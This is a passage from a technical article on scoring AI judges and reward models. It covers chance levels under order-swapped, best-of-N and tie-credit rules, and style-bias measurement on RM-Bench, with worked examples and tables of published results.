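Averaging the two orders would also remove that arbitrariness, but it gives more credit for lucky guesses. The judge from the previous section, which knows the answer to 40% of the pairs, gets 70% with averaging, however it guesses on the rest. Under the JudgeBench rule, it gets 40% if it picks the first response on the other pairs, and an expected 55% if it flips a coin. The rule removes less of this credit when the judge's guesses stay the same in both orders, so a judge that falls back on an irrelevant preference, such as length, still gets 70%.

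If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, a developer who runs the judge only once per pair gets a result that depends on the order. In training, this adds noise to the reward.

Newer models still change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In *MIMEO*, a study of AI agents that imitate named experts, Kassis (2026) had four models judge pairs of answers in both orders, asking which answer gave better advice and which reflected the expert more closely. Depending on the question and the set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, GPT-5.6 on 54% to 79%, Grok 4.6 on 60% to 93% and DeepSeek-V4 on 32% to 71%.

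Those comparisons have no correct answer, and the judges could declare ties, so the figures don't apply to JudgeBench. Kassis also warns against comparing them with 50%, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often a judge ties. An unbiased guesser that ties with probability $t$ agrees with itself with probability $(1-t)^2/2 + t^2$. This is 50% without ties and reaches its minimum of 33.3% when $t$ is one third. DeepSeek's lowest result, 32%, is slightly below the expected agreement for any unbiased guesser.

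### The case against

The main objection is that the rule scores a pair zero whether the judge is unsure or reliably wrong. A system that runs both orders can detect a reversal and treat it as a tie, ask another judge or send the pair to a person, but it can't detect an error that the judge makes in both orders. For such a system, a judge that reverses itself on 30% of pairs and is wrong in both orders on 10% may be much more useful than one that reverses itself on 10% and is wrong in both orders on 30%, but both score 60%.

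The score also combines accuracy with consistency. For a judge without ties, let $a$ be its average accuracy over the two orders and $r$ the share of pairs on which it reverses itself. Each reversal is right in one run and wrong in the other, so the order-swapped accuracy is $a - r/2$. The chance level is $(1-r)/2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\left(a - \frac{r}{2}\right) - \frac{1-r}{2} = a - \frac{1}{2}$$

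The margin over chance is therefore the same as with simple averaging. Order-swapped accuracy adds a penalty for reversals, which an evaluator could just as well report separately.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that training can raise a judge's headline score by making it more consistent, without making it right more often. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge with reinforcement learning. One earned a reward for each right verdict, and the other only if it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the collection of correctness tests by Frick and colleagues, the second version reversed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for the first. Its order-swapped accuracy, the headline score, was 43.9% instead of 39.1%, but its average accuracy over the two orders was nearly the same, at 58.3% compared with 58.8%.

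Goal-reversed prompts, which ask the judge for the worse response, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's JudgeBench score from 60.00% to 66.00%. Song, Zheng and Luo acknowledge that they haven't determined how much of the gain came from better agreement between orders and how much from higher accuracy within each run.

The rule can also exaggerate differences between types of judge. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version that rates each response alone, so it can tie but can't reverse its verdict when the order changes. On PPE Correctness it got 53.8% of pairs right and tied on 9.4%, which puts it almost 15 points ahead of the version that reads both responses together, at 39.1%. That lead comes entirely from the other version's reversals, since the two score about the same, 58.5% and 58.8%, when ties get half credit and the other version's accuracy is averaged over the two orders. On JudgeBench,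 the same change in scoring narrows the lead from 57.7% against 42.0% to 61.7% against 57.3%, but doesn't remove it.

Scores in the same table can also mislead when they follow different rules. *J1* follows earlier work in using a single order for PPE Correctness and both orders for JudgeBench in its main results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 54.7% on the former and 32.3% on the latter, which makes JudgeBench look far harder for it. The gap nearly disappears when both benchmarks are scored the same way. The model's average accuracy is 54.4% on PPE Correctness and 54.9% on JudgeBench, and its order-swapped accuracy is 30.2% and 32.3%, respectively.

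A developer could raise a judge's order-swapped accuracy without changing the judge. Software that sorted the two responses alphabetically before every call would show the judge the same prompt in both runs. At temperature zero the verdicts would match, so the reversal rate would drop to zero. If alphabetical order is unrelated to correctness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on JudgeBench should rise from 32.3% to about 55%. Its position bias would remain, but alphabetical order would determine which response benefits from it. A judge can therefore be highly consistent and still have position bias, so evaluators should check whether a system reorders its inputs.

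Some researchers treat the effect of order as noise to average out instead of a fault to penalise. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 judge 300 items from the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, each with four responses. Combining its ratings over seven different orders raised its accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33%. Repeating the same order several times brought no reliable gain, so the improvement came from varying the order. Verdicts that change with the order can therefore still contain information about which response is correct, and a rule that gives zero for every contradiction discards that information.

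Huang and colleagues use a different method for JudgeBench. Their baseline judge sees each pair in only one order. Their system then runs both orders and flags the pair for review if the verdicts disagree. In a further pass, the model answers the question itself and then compares both responses with its answer. The system changes the original verdict only if this pass supports the same winner. Because the baseline uses a single order, its scores aren't comparable with those in the JudgeBench paper.

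Averaging estimates how often a single verdict will be right, so it suits a developer who will run the judge once per pair in random order. Order-swapped accuracy is suited to a developer who will run both orders and act only on matching verdicts, but they also need to know how often the judge is wrong in both orders. Skywork-8B, for example, is right in both orders on 53.4% of JudgeBench pairs, wrong in both on 27.7% and inconsistent on 18.9%, so its matching verdicts are correct 66% of the time. If evaluators publish the number of pairs with each combination of right, wrong, tied and invalid verdicts, readers can calculate the score and chance level under any of these rules.

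## Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N selection, a grader compares N responses to the same prompt and passes the item if it ranks the one correct response first. Picking a response uniformly at random gives a chance level of 1/N. RewardBench 2 uses four responses in five of its six domains, so the chance level in those domains is 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses a different rule, which lowers the chance level of the overall average to about 21%.

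### One correct response in four

Suppose the correct response stands in position $i$ in a share $f_i$ of the items, and a content-blind judge picks position $i$ with probability $q_i$. Its expected score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i q_i$$

As with pairs, the expected accuracy of guessing among N responses is 1/N if the best response appears equally often in each position or the judge favours no position. Unlike order-swapped accuracy, it doesn't depend on how consistent the guesser is.

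Malik and colleagues preferred four responses to two because a lower baseline leaves more room between random guessing and strong performance. It also makes low scores easier to interpret. The leading reward models that score around 40% on precise instruction following get about 64 of 160 prompts right, while guessing would get 40 on average. Their scores are poor but well above chance, whereas 40% on a pairwise test would be below chance.

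The refusal shortcut in the first RewardBench seems to be even stronger in RewardBench 2. For the safety domain, Malik and colleagues combined one response that declines the request with three that comply. By that description, a grader that always preferred a refusal would score close to 100% on safety. If it guessed in the other domains, its overall average would be about 33%. High safety scores, which reach 96.9% among the top models in the paper, may therefore reflect a general preference for caution as well as good judgment.

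### Two ways to test an AI judge

An evaluator can put all four responses in one prompt and ask the judge which is best, or ask it to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. Rating takes four calls per item instead of one. The released code uses the single prompt by default, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The order of the responses matters with the single prompt, as it does for pairs. Malik and colleagues don't describe how they order the four responses, so anyone who runs this prompt should confirm that the script moves the correct one to a random position. If it does, replacing the judge with a function that always returns "A" should give a score of about 25%. Random placement keeps the chance level at 25%, but judges can still be sensitive to order, as Huang and colleagues found on the factuality items.

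A judge that reads the responses together, rather than rating each one alone, can also see which answer most of them give. One maths item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute, but all three wrong ones call it obtuse, so a judge that followed the majority would get this item wrong.

Judges that rate each response separately often produce ties. RewardBench 2 gives the judge 1 point if the correct response alone has the highest rating, 0.5 if it ties with one other response, 0.33 if it ties with two, and 0.25 if all four are equal. The judge gets no credit if wrong responses tie above the correct one.

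This credit keeps every guesser at 25%. Suppose a content-blind judge gives its top rating to $m$ of the four responses. The correct response is among them with probability $m/4$, and the judge then earns $1/m$ of a point, so its expected score is

$$\frac{m}{4} \times \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The number of tied responses cancels out of a guesser's expected score. If ties counted as wrong, a guesser would earn points only when it rated one response above all the others, and its score would depend on how many different ratings it used.

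| Content-blind judge | With tie credit | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every response the same rating | 25% | 0% |
| Gives 8 or 9 at random | 25% | 6.25% |
| Gives 1 to 10 at random | 25% | 20.25% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, since judges seldom use the whole scale. Like half credit on pairs, the credit for a tie equals the expected result of breaking it at random. An evaluator who has the judge's probability for each rating can also average the ratings, weighted by those probabilities, which gives a finer scale and fewer ties.

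Tie credit seems to have little effect on most published results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a collection of item-level RewardBench 2 results for 188 graders, contains fractional scores in about 2% of its rows. Since no fraction exceeds 0.5, replacing them all with zero would lower the average grader's score by at most one point. But the 2% is an average over all graders, and ties are rare among reward models, so the effect could be much larger for individual judges.

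Malik and colleagues ran AI judges with both prompts and reported the better result for each judge. This slightly favours AI judges over reward models, which have only one result. A judge that guessed at random would be expected to gain about half a point on the overall average. A real judge that handles one prompt much better than the other could gain more, though a developer could also choose the prompt that works best. Malik and colleagues add that the safety filters of some commercial models may have blocked requests in the safety domain. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the chance level there, as it does on pairs.

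### The Ties domain and the overall average

In the Ties domain, a prompt can have many right answers, and a grader has to put every one of them above every wrong one. If it scores the answers at random, all orderings are equally likely. With $c$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones, the probability that the right answers fill the top $c$ places is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{c+w}{c}} = \frac{c!\,w!}{(c+w)!}$$

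A random ordering has a one in 120 chance of placing three right answers above seven wrong ones. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and with seven wrong ones the chance is one in 3,432. Some prompts have more than 20 answers in total. The code therefore always has AI judges rate each answer separately in this domain, even when the other domains use the single prompt.

The Ties score also requires the margin between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Suppose a reward model scores two right answers, "red" and "green", at 6.0 and 5.5, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 4.0. The order is correct and the margin of 1.5 exceeds the spread of 0.5, so the model meets both conditions. If "red" scored 8.0 and "green" 5.0, the order would still be correct, but the spread of 3.0 would exceed the margin of 1.0. Using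 such a reward model in training would push the language model towards answering "red" every time.

Coarse ratings are less of a problem in the Ties domain than in the others. A judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1 has no spread among the right answers, so it passes easily. Some reward models that are good at picking a single winner score lower on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 96.6% on Focus but 67.4% on Ties.

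The paper doesn't give the weights of the two conditions, but they hardly affect the chance level. If the margin runs from the lowest-scored right answer to the highest-scored wrong one, as in the example, a grader can meet the second condition only if it also meets the first, because the spread can't be negative. So if the weights add up to one, a guesser's expected score on a prompt is no higher than its probability of getting the order right. This probability is close to zero for prompts with several right answers and many wrong ones.

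The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains. If a guesser gets 25% in five of them and nothing in Ties, its average is

$$\frac{5 \times 25\% + 0\%}{6} = 20.8\%$$

The exact figure depends on the mix of Ties prompts, since a prompt with a single right answer among $n$ is easier to guess, with a 1 in $n$ chance. But even a guesser that scored 10% on Ties would average only 22.5% overall. The 25% random baseline that Malik and colleagues give applies to the five accuracy domains and is too high for the overall score.

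Malik and colleagues deliberately trained two bad reward models on data with flipped preferences, so that the worse response often carried the "chosen" label. One scored about 22% on RewardBench 2, 54.2% on the first RewardBench and 50.7% on RM-Bench. Against a chance baseline of 21% for RewardBench 2, this model is close to chance on all three benchmarks, whereas a baseline of 25% would make it seem worse than guessing on RewardBench 2 alone.

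The other scored 6.1%, 21.9% and 33.1%, so it had learned to prefer wrong responses. Reversing its preferences would give about 78% on the first RewardBench, where each item has only two responses. The reversed score can't be calculated this way for RewardBench 2, because the response a model scores lowest out of four isn't necessarily the correct one.

### Best-of-N in other benchmarks

RewardMATH (Kim et al., 2024) has one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem, so the chance level is 10%. The problems come from MATH500, a set of competition-style maths questions, and the solutions come from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025).

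The best-of-N part of *RMB* has 3,786 lists, each with one winner and between two and five losers. The winner is the response that GPT-4 rated higher, so the losers aren't always wrong. A grader passes only if it prefers the winner to every loser. With $L$ losers, a reward model that assigns random scores passes with probability $1/(L+1)$, which is 33.3% for two losers and 16.7% for five.

The formula for AI judges uses a separate verdict for each winner-loser pair, and one wrong verdict fails the item. A judge that guesses at random therefore passes with probability $(1/2)^L$ for $L$ losers, or 25% for two losers and 3.1% for five. A reward model uses a single score for the winner in all its comparisons, so the comparisons tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, the same list can have a much lower chance level for an AI judge than for a reward model.

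The published results fit this explanation. On helpfulness, the reward model Tulu-v2.5-13b gets 56.2% of the pairs and 35.5% of the lists right. The AI judge Llama2-70b-chat does better on pairs (61.3%) but worse on lists (28.9%). Across all 19 graders, scores on lists are about 18 points lower than on pairs, and AI judges generally lose more than reward models. Two Skywork judges have identical harmlessness scores in both formats to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

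Frick and colleagues use a different measure in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose correctness part has 32 responses per prompt, all from the same language model. For each K from 1 to 32, they take random samples of K responses, let the reward model pick its favourite and record how often that response is correct. If $\hat{R}$ is the reward model's score, $g$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $S_K$ is the sample, the result is

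$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

The chance level for picking a correct response out of K is the share of the language model's responses to the prompt that are correct. It is the same for every K, rather than 1/K, because a sample can contain any number of correct responses. Frick and colleagues discard prompts that the language model always got right or always got wrong. With some exceptions, they also discard prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, so the chance level for most prompts is between 10% and 90%.

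Suppose eight of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct, and a grader picks one from a random sample of K responses. Random guessing scores 25% at every K. A perfect grader also scores 25% at K = 1, where there is only one response to pick, but about 70% at K = 4 and 100% at K = 32. A useful reward model's curve rises between these two lines. A falling curve means that the responses the model scores highest are wrong more often than a random pick. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' curves eventually fell on the coding test MBPP-Plus. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

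Three numbers summarise each curve. The first is its maximum. Every curve starts at the chance level, so a reward model that always preferred wrong responses would have the same maximum as a guesser. The second is the score at the end of the curve, at K = 32, where that model would score below the guesser. The third is the average squared error relative to the best response in the sample. When responses are only right or wrong, this is how often the reward model misses a correct response that was available. In the example with eight correct responses, a guesser's error is about 0.67 and a perfect reward model's is zero.

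AI judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once, so Frick and colleagues give them five pairs of responses to each prompt. Each pair has one correct and one wrong response, which brings the chance level back to 50%.

| Format | Responses per item | To pass an item | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, five domains | 4 | Rank the correct response first, with partial credit for ties | 25% |
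| RewardBench 2, Ties | Varies, sometimes over 20 | Score all right answers above all wrong ones | Near 0% for most mixes |
| RewardMATH | 10 | Rank the correct response first | 10% |
| *RMB*, reward models | 3 to 6 | Score the winner above every loser | 16.7% to 33.3% |
| *RMB*, AI judges | 3 to 6 | Prefer the winner in every pair | 3.1% to 25% for coin flips |
| PPE, best-of-K | 1 to 32 | Pick any correct response | Share of correct responses |

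### How the wrong responses affect difficulty

The number of responses fixes the chance level of an ordinary best-of-N test, but the difficulty also depends on where the wrong responses come from. In the maths part of the first RewardBench, a human wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. *AceMath* (2024) notes that human solutions are usually shorter and less detailed. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise the author instead of checking the maths. RewardMATH uses GPT-4's rewrite of the correct solution, which removes much of that difference. Reward models had scored over 95% on the older pairs, but most scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

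The larger number of wrong solutions explains only part of this drop. A reward model that preferred the correct solution in 95% of pairs would lose an average of 0.45 comparisons per item against nine wrong solutions, so it would fail at most 45% of items and score at least 55%. A model that scores 30% can be right in at most about 92% of pairs. Its actual pairwise accuracy is probably much lower, because a correct solution with a low score tends to lose to several wrong ones at once.

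Malik and colleagues tested how the source of errors affects difficulty while building the factuality domain. They collected natural errors, which models made when answering normally, and induced errors, which models made because a system prompt told them to include subtle mistakes. Each prompt had four responses, so random guessing would score 25% with either kind of error. Reward models scored lowest when all the wrong responses contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, perhaps because a model told to make mistakes leaves recognisable traces.

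A benchmark made only of natural errors would therefore be harder but smaller, since models don't always make enough mistakes on a given prompt. The final domain combines 213 natural items with 269 induced ones, for a total of 482, although the paper gives 475 prompts for the domain. PPE avoids induced errors by sampling ordinary responses and checking them automatically, but that restricts it to tasks where such checks are possible.

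Filtering also changes the difficulty. After GPT-4o had labelled the factuality responses, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate and discarded the prompts on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. This removes some wrong labels, but probably also some of the hardest correct ones. By this account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled response on every remaining prompt, yet it scored only 73.3% on factuality when used as a judge on the finished benchmark. It may have judged the same responses differently because the filtering question was only about accuracy, while the benchmark's prompts call for an overall judgment. The order of the responses or the use of separate ratings may also have contributed.

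Whether the four responses came from one model or several made no clear difference to difficulty in the factuality domain. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took all four from the same model, so that a well-written response that ignored the instruction wouldn't compete with a poor one that followed it. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A reward model would therefore have an advantage if its base model had written most of the correct responses, or a disadvantage if it had written most of the wrong ones. Drawing responses from many models reduces both effects.

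## Hard accuracy when style favours the wrong answer

RM-Bench measures hard accuracy on pairs in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. Random guessing scores 50% on average on these pairs, but a judge that can't tell correct responses from wrong ones can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which style it favours. To interpret a hard score, readers therefore also need the scores on pairs where style is equal or favours the correct response.

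### Nine comparisons per prompt

Each prompt has three correct responses and three wrong ones, with one of each written in a concise style, in detailed plain text, and in detailed Markdown. Comparing each correct response with each wrong one gives a 3×3 matrix.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
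| **Correct: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match. Easy accuracy is the average of the lower triangle, where the correct response has more style, and hard accuracy is the average of the upper triangle. The overall score is the average of all three.

A reward model only has to score the six responses, and those scores determine all nine results. An AI judge that compares pairs needs nine calls per prompt, or 18 to judge each pair in both orders.

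Suppose a reward model gives the correct responses 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5, in order of increasing style, and the wrong ones 1.5, 2.6 and 3.3. The correct response scores higher when the styles match and when the wrong response is plainer, so normal and easy accuracy on this prompt are both 100%. But every wrong response scores higher than every correct one in a plainer style, so hard accuracy is zero. The model's scores do distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, but they depend more on style.

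### What the rewrites change

GPT-4o tends to write detailed, formatted responses, so Liu and colleagues treated its original responses as the Markdown versions. They then asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, and to summarise the resulting plain text. The table shows average lengths in tokens, with the correct response before the slash and the wrong one after it.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Markdown |
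|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Maths | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

The difference in style between paired responses varies greatly by domain. A hard chat pair can compare a 40-token response with a 489-token one, while the largest average gap in code is between 503 and 658 tokens. The same preference for length could therefore lower hard accuracy more in chat than in code.

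The rewrites also changed content as well as style. In safety, removing the Markdown cut the correct responses from 385 tokens to 172, a larger drop than removing formatting symbols alone would cause. In the paper's example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct Markdown response describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, and the plain-text version omits all of them. A judge that prefers the Markdown version may be rewarding a better explanation.

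Rewriting responses in a different style can also make errors easier or harder to spot. One coding prompt asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number. The concise version contains only the faulty code and a neutral description, but the two longer versions also include the false claim that `round` behaves as required, which gives a careful judge an extra clue. The paper explains how annotators checked the original chat responses, but not whether anyone rechecked the rewrites.

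Even the normal pairs aren't perfectly balanced in length. In chat, the longer wrong responses have about 16% more tokens than the correct ones of the same style. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that always picking the longer response scores 46.8% overall on RM-Bench. If that rule gets every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, its accuracy on normal pairs must be about 40%.

### What guessers score

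Three content-blind judges show the range of possible results. The second and third use only the style category, and guess when both responses are in the same category.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers more style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers less style | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A judge that ignores content and picks the more elaborate response with probability $p$ scores $p$ on easy pairs and $1-p$ on hard ones. The chance level for a judge's hard accuracy is therefore 100% minus its easy accuracy. For example, a judge that scores 90% on easy pairs would score 10% on hard pairs if it ignored content, so a judge that scores 40% on them is well above chance.

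A judge that can't tell which answer is correct and has no style bias would get a hard accuracy of 50%. A score clearly below that shows a style bias, though the judge may also be unable to tell which answer is correct. One reward model in the 2024 results, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, scored 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal ones and 15.5% on hard ones, which is close to what a judge with a strong style bias would get if it ignored content. SteerLM-70B scored 48.3%, 54.9% and 54.3%, close to random guessing. The two models have almost the same average, at 52.2% and 52.5%, although their hard accuracies are 39 points apart.

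The refusal shortcut from the two RewardBench benchmarks also works here, in the same way at every difficulty level. A judge that always preferred refusals would score 64% on safety if every prompt counted equally. The 2024 results instead average the separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts, so this judge would score 50%.

### The 2024 results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score in the 2024 paper, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Liu and colleagues describe the hard score as below random guessing. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy pairs, 67.6% on normal pairs and 69.4% on hard pairs. It has the highest hard accuracy of the 20 models in the paper's main table but ranks fourteenth by average score. In the full results, a Tulu model does slightly better on hard pairs, at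 69.6%.

SOLAR's lead on hard pairs comes partly from a preference for plainer responses. It is 12 points less accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In maths it scored 60.0% on hard pairs and 44.5% on easy ones. A judge that ignored correctness and preferred the plainer response 60% of the time would score 60% on hard pairs and 40% on easy ones.

Skywork's overall hard accuracy is below 50% when chat, maths, code and safety are weighted equally, as they are in the paper. If every prompt counted equally, it would be about 51%, because Skywork does very well on safety, which has many prompts. The style bias is still clear in the other three domains, where its hard accuracy is 33.9% (chat), 28.4% (maths) and 30.7% (code).

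The paper gives two different counts of chat prompts, 183 and 129. Skywork's chat score of 33.88% is possible with 183 prompts (186 correct comparisons out of 549) but not with 129, so the published chat scores seem to come from the larger set.

### Separating content from style

A simple model can estimate how much of a judge's score comes from content and how much from style. Suppose the judge's preference for the correct response is the sum of a content signal $c$, a style effect and random noise that follows a standard normal distribution. The style effect is $+s$ on easy pairs, zero on normal pairs and $-s$ on hard pairs. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, the three accuracies are

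$$\text{easy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{hard} = \Phi(c-s)$$

The z-score of an accuracy reverses this function. An accuracy of 50% has a z-score of 0, 84% has a z-score of 1, and 16% has a z-score of −1. With $z_E$ and $z_H$ for the z-scores of easy and hard accuracy,

$$c = \frac{z_E + z_H}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{z_E - z_H}{2}$$

Skywork's easy accuracy is 89.0% (z = 1.23) and its hard accuracy is 46.6% (z = −0.09). Half the sum of these z-scores gives a content signal of 0.57, and half their difference gives a style bias of 0.66. Hard accuracy falls below 50% exactly when the style bias is larger than the content signal, as it is here.

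| Model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content signal | Style bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 0.06 | 1.07 |

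Skywork and BTRM have a stronger content signal than SOLAR, even though Skywork's hard accuracy is almost 23 points lower and BTRM's is about half of SOLAR's. SOLAR's negative bias means it leans towards the plainer response.

The normal pairs provide a check, because the calculation doesn't use them. The model predicts a normal accuracy of 71.6% for Skywork and 63.6% for SOLAR, and the actual scores are 74.7% and 67.6%. It underestimates normal accuracy for all six reward models in the table, by between one and four points. This is probably because the effect of style varies from prompt to prompt, which adds noise to the easy and hard pairs but not to the normal pairs, where the styles match.

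The model also assumes that style helps a correct response as much as it helps a wrong one, and that rewriting a response leaves its content signal unchanged. The rewritten examples show that the second assumption doesn't always hold. The model treats all style differences alike, although a formatting change and a tenfold increase in length probably don't have the same effect.

Skywork's overall content signal of 0.57 hides large differences between domains. The same calculation gives 0.60 in chat, 0.29 in maths and 0.10 in code, but 1.53 on harmless safety prompts and 2.11 on harmful ones. These estimates are also subject to the sampling error of the accuracies, which is larger than it would be for 11,943 independent comparisons because the nine comparisons for each prompt share the same responses.

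### Reducing style bias by reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias from a reward model without collecting new data. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 preference pairs and then worked out how much each pair contributed to the bias.

The method involves sampling many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recording each copy's loss on the training pairs and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. If copies with a lower loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a lower loss on hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. This estimated effect is called a *susceptibility*.

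They then specified the change they wanted: a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. With the susceptibilities in a matrix $\hat\chi$ and the desired changes in a vector $d\mu$, the weight of training pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat{\chi}^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\hat{\chi}^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. About 5% of pairs got a negative weight, so the authors swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. Finally, they trained the reward model again with the new weights.

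A second version set separate targets for the three difficulty levels in each of five domains, counting the two kinds of safety prompt as separate domains. A cruder method set the weights by the difference in length alone. The table applies the content-and-style calculation to the reported results. The length-only row comes from a single run, and the other rows are averages over five runs.

| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content signal | Style bias |
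|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 0.24 | −0.34 |

The three-target version gained 14.2 points on hard pairs and lost 14.0 on easy ones. Its overall RM-Bench score barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the gain came from less style bias rather than better recognition of correct responses. The fifteen-target version reduced the bias less but kept the content signal intact. However, it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, while the three-target version lost 1.4.

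The overall figures for three targets combine a success in chat, no effect in code and a failure in safety. In chat, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which nearly eliminated the style bias. Normal accuracy rose by one point. In code, hard accuracy barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%. On harmless safety prompts, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

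Wang and colleagues traced most of that last drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model not to refuse harmless requests, but a method that penalises length gives them little weight or reverses them. Restoring their original weight reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without lowering the gain in hard accuracy.

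These gains are not an independent test, because RM-Bench was used both to set the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 was also consulted when the settings were chosen. Reusing the same weights to train other models gives some evidence that the method found a real property of the data. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

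The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 chips. For comparison, the paper cites SteerRM, which suppresses formatting-related features in a trained reward model without further training. Its largest gain on hard pairs was 10.3 points in its main setup and 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench samples to find the features.

### The best hard accuracies since 2024

Much larger gains have come from more and better training data. Wang and colleagues reproduce a comparison from the developers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, in which the strongest model, trained on about 40 million preference pairs, reaches 93.5% on hard pairs. This is the highest hard accuracy among recent results that report the three levels separately. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists lower hard accuracies for several reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

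| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content signal | Style bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.1% | 0.59 | 0.12 |

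The smallest RM-R1 model in this table has about the same content signal as the Skywork model that led in 2024, and slightly lower normal accuracy. Its hard accuracy is more than 21 points higher because its style bias is much smaller. The new Skywork models improved mainly by strengthening their content signal. The strongest one still has as much style bias as the reweighted Gemma model, but its content signal is more than four times as strong, so style rarely decides the result.

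Nandakishore found a similar pattern across several benchmarks. When the correct response was the shorter one, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters preferred the longer response in 8.2% of pairs, compared with 34.2% for Qwen3-8B used as an AI judge.

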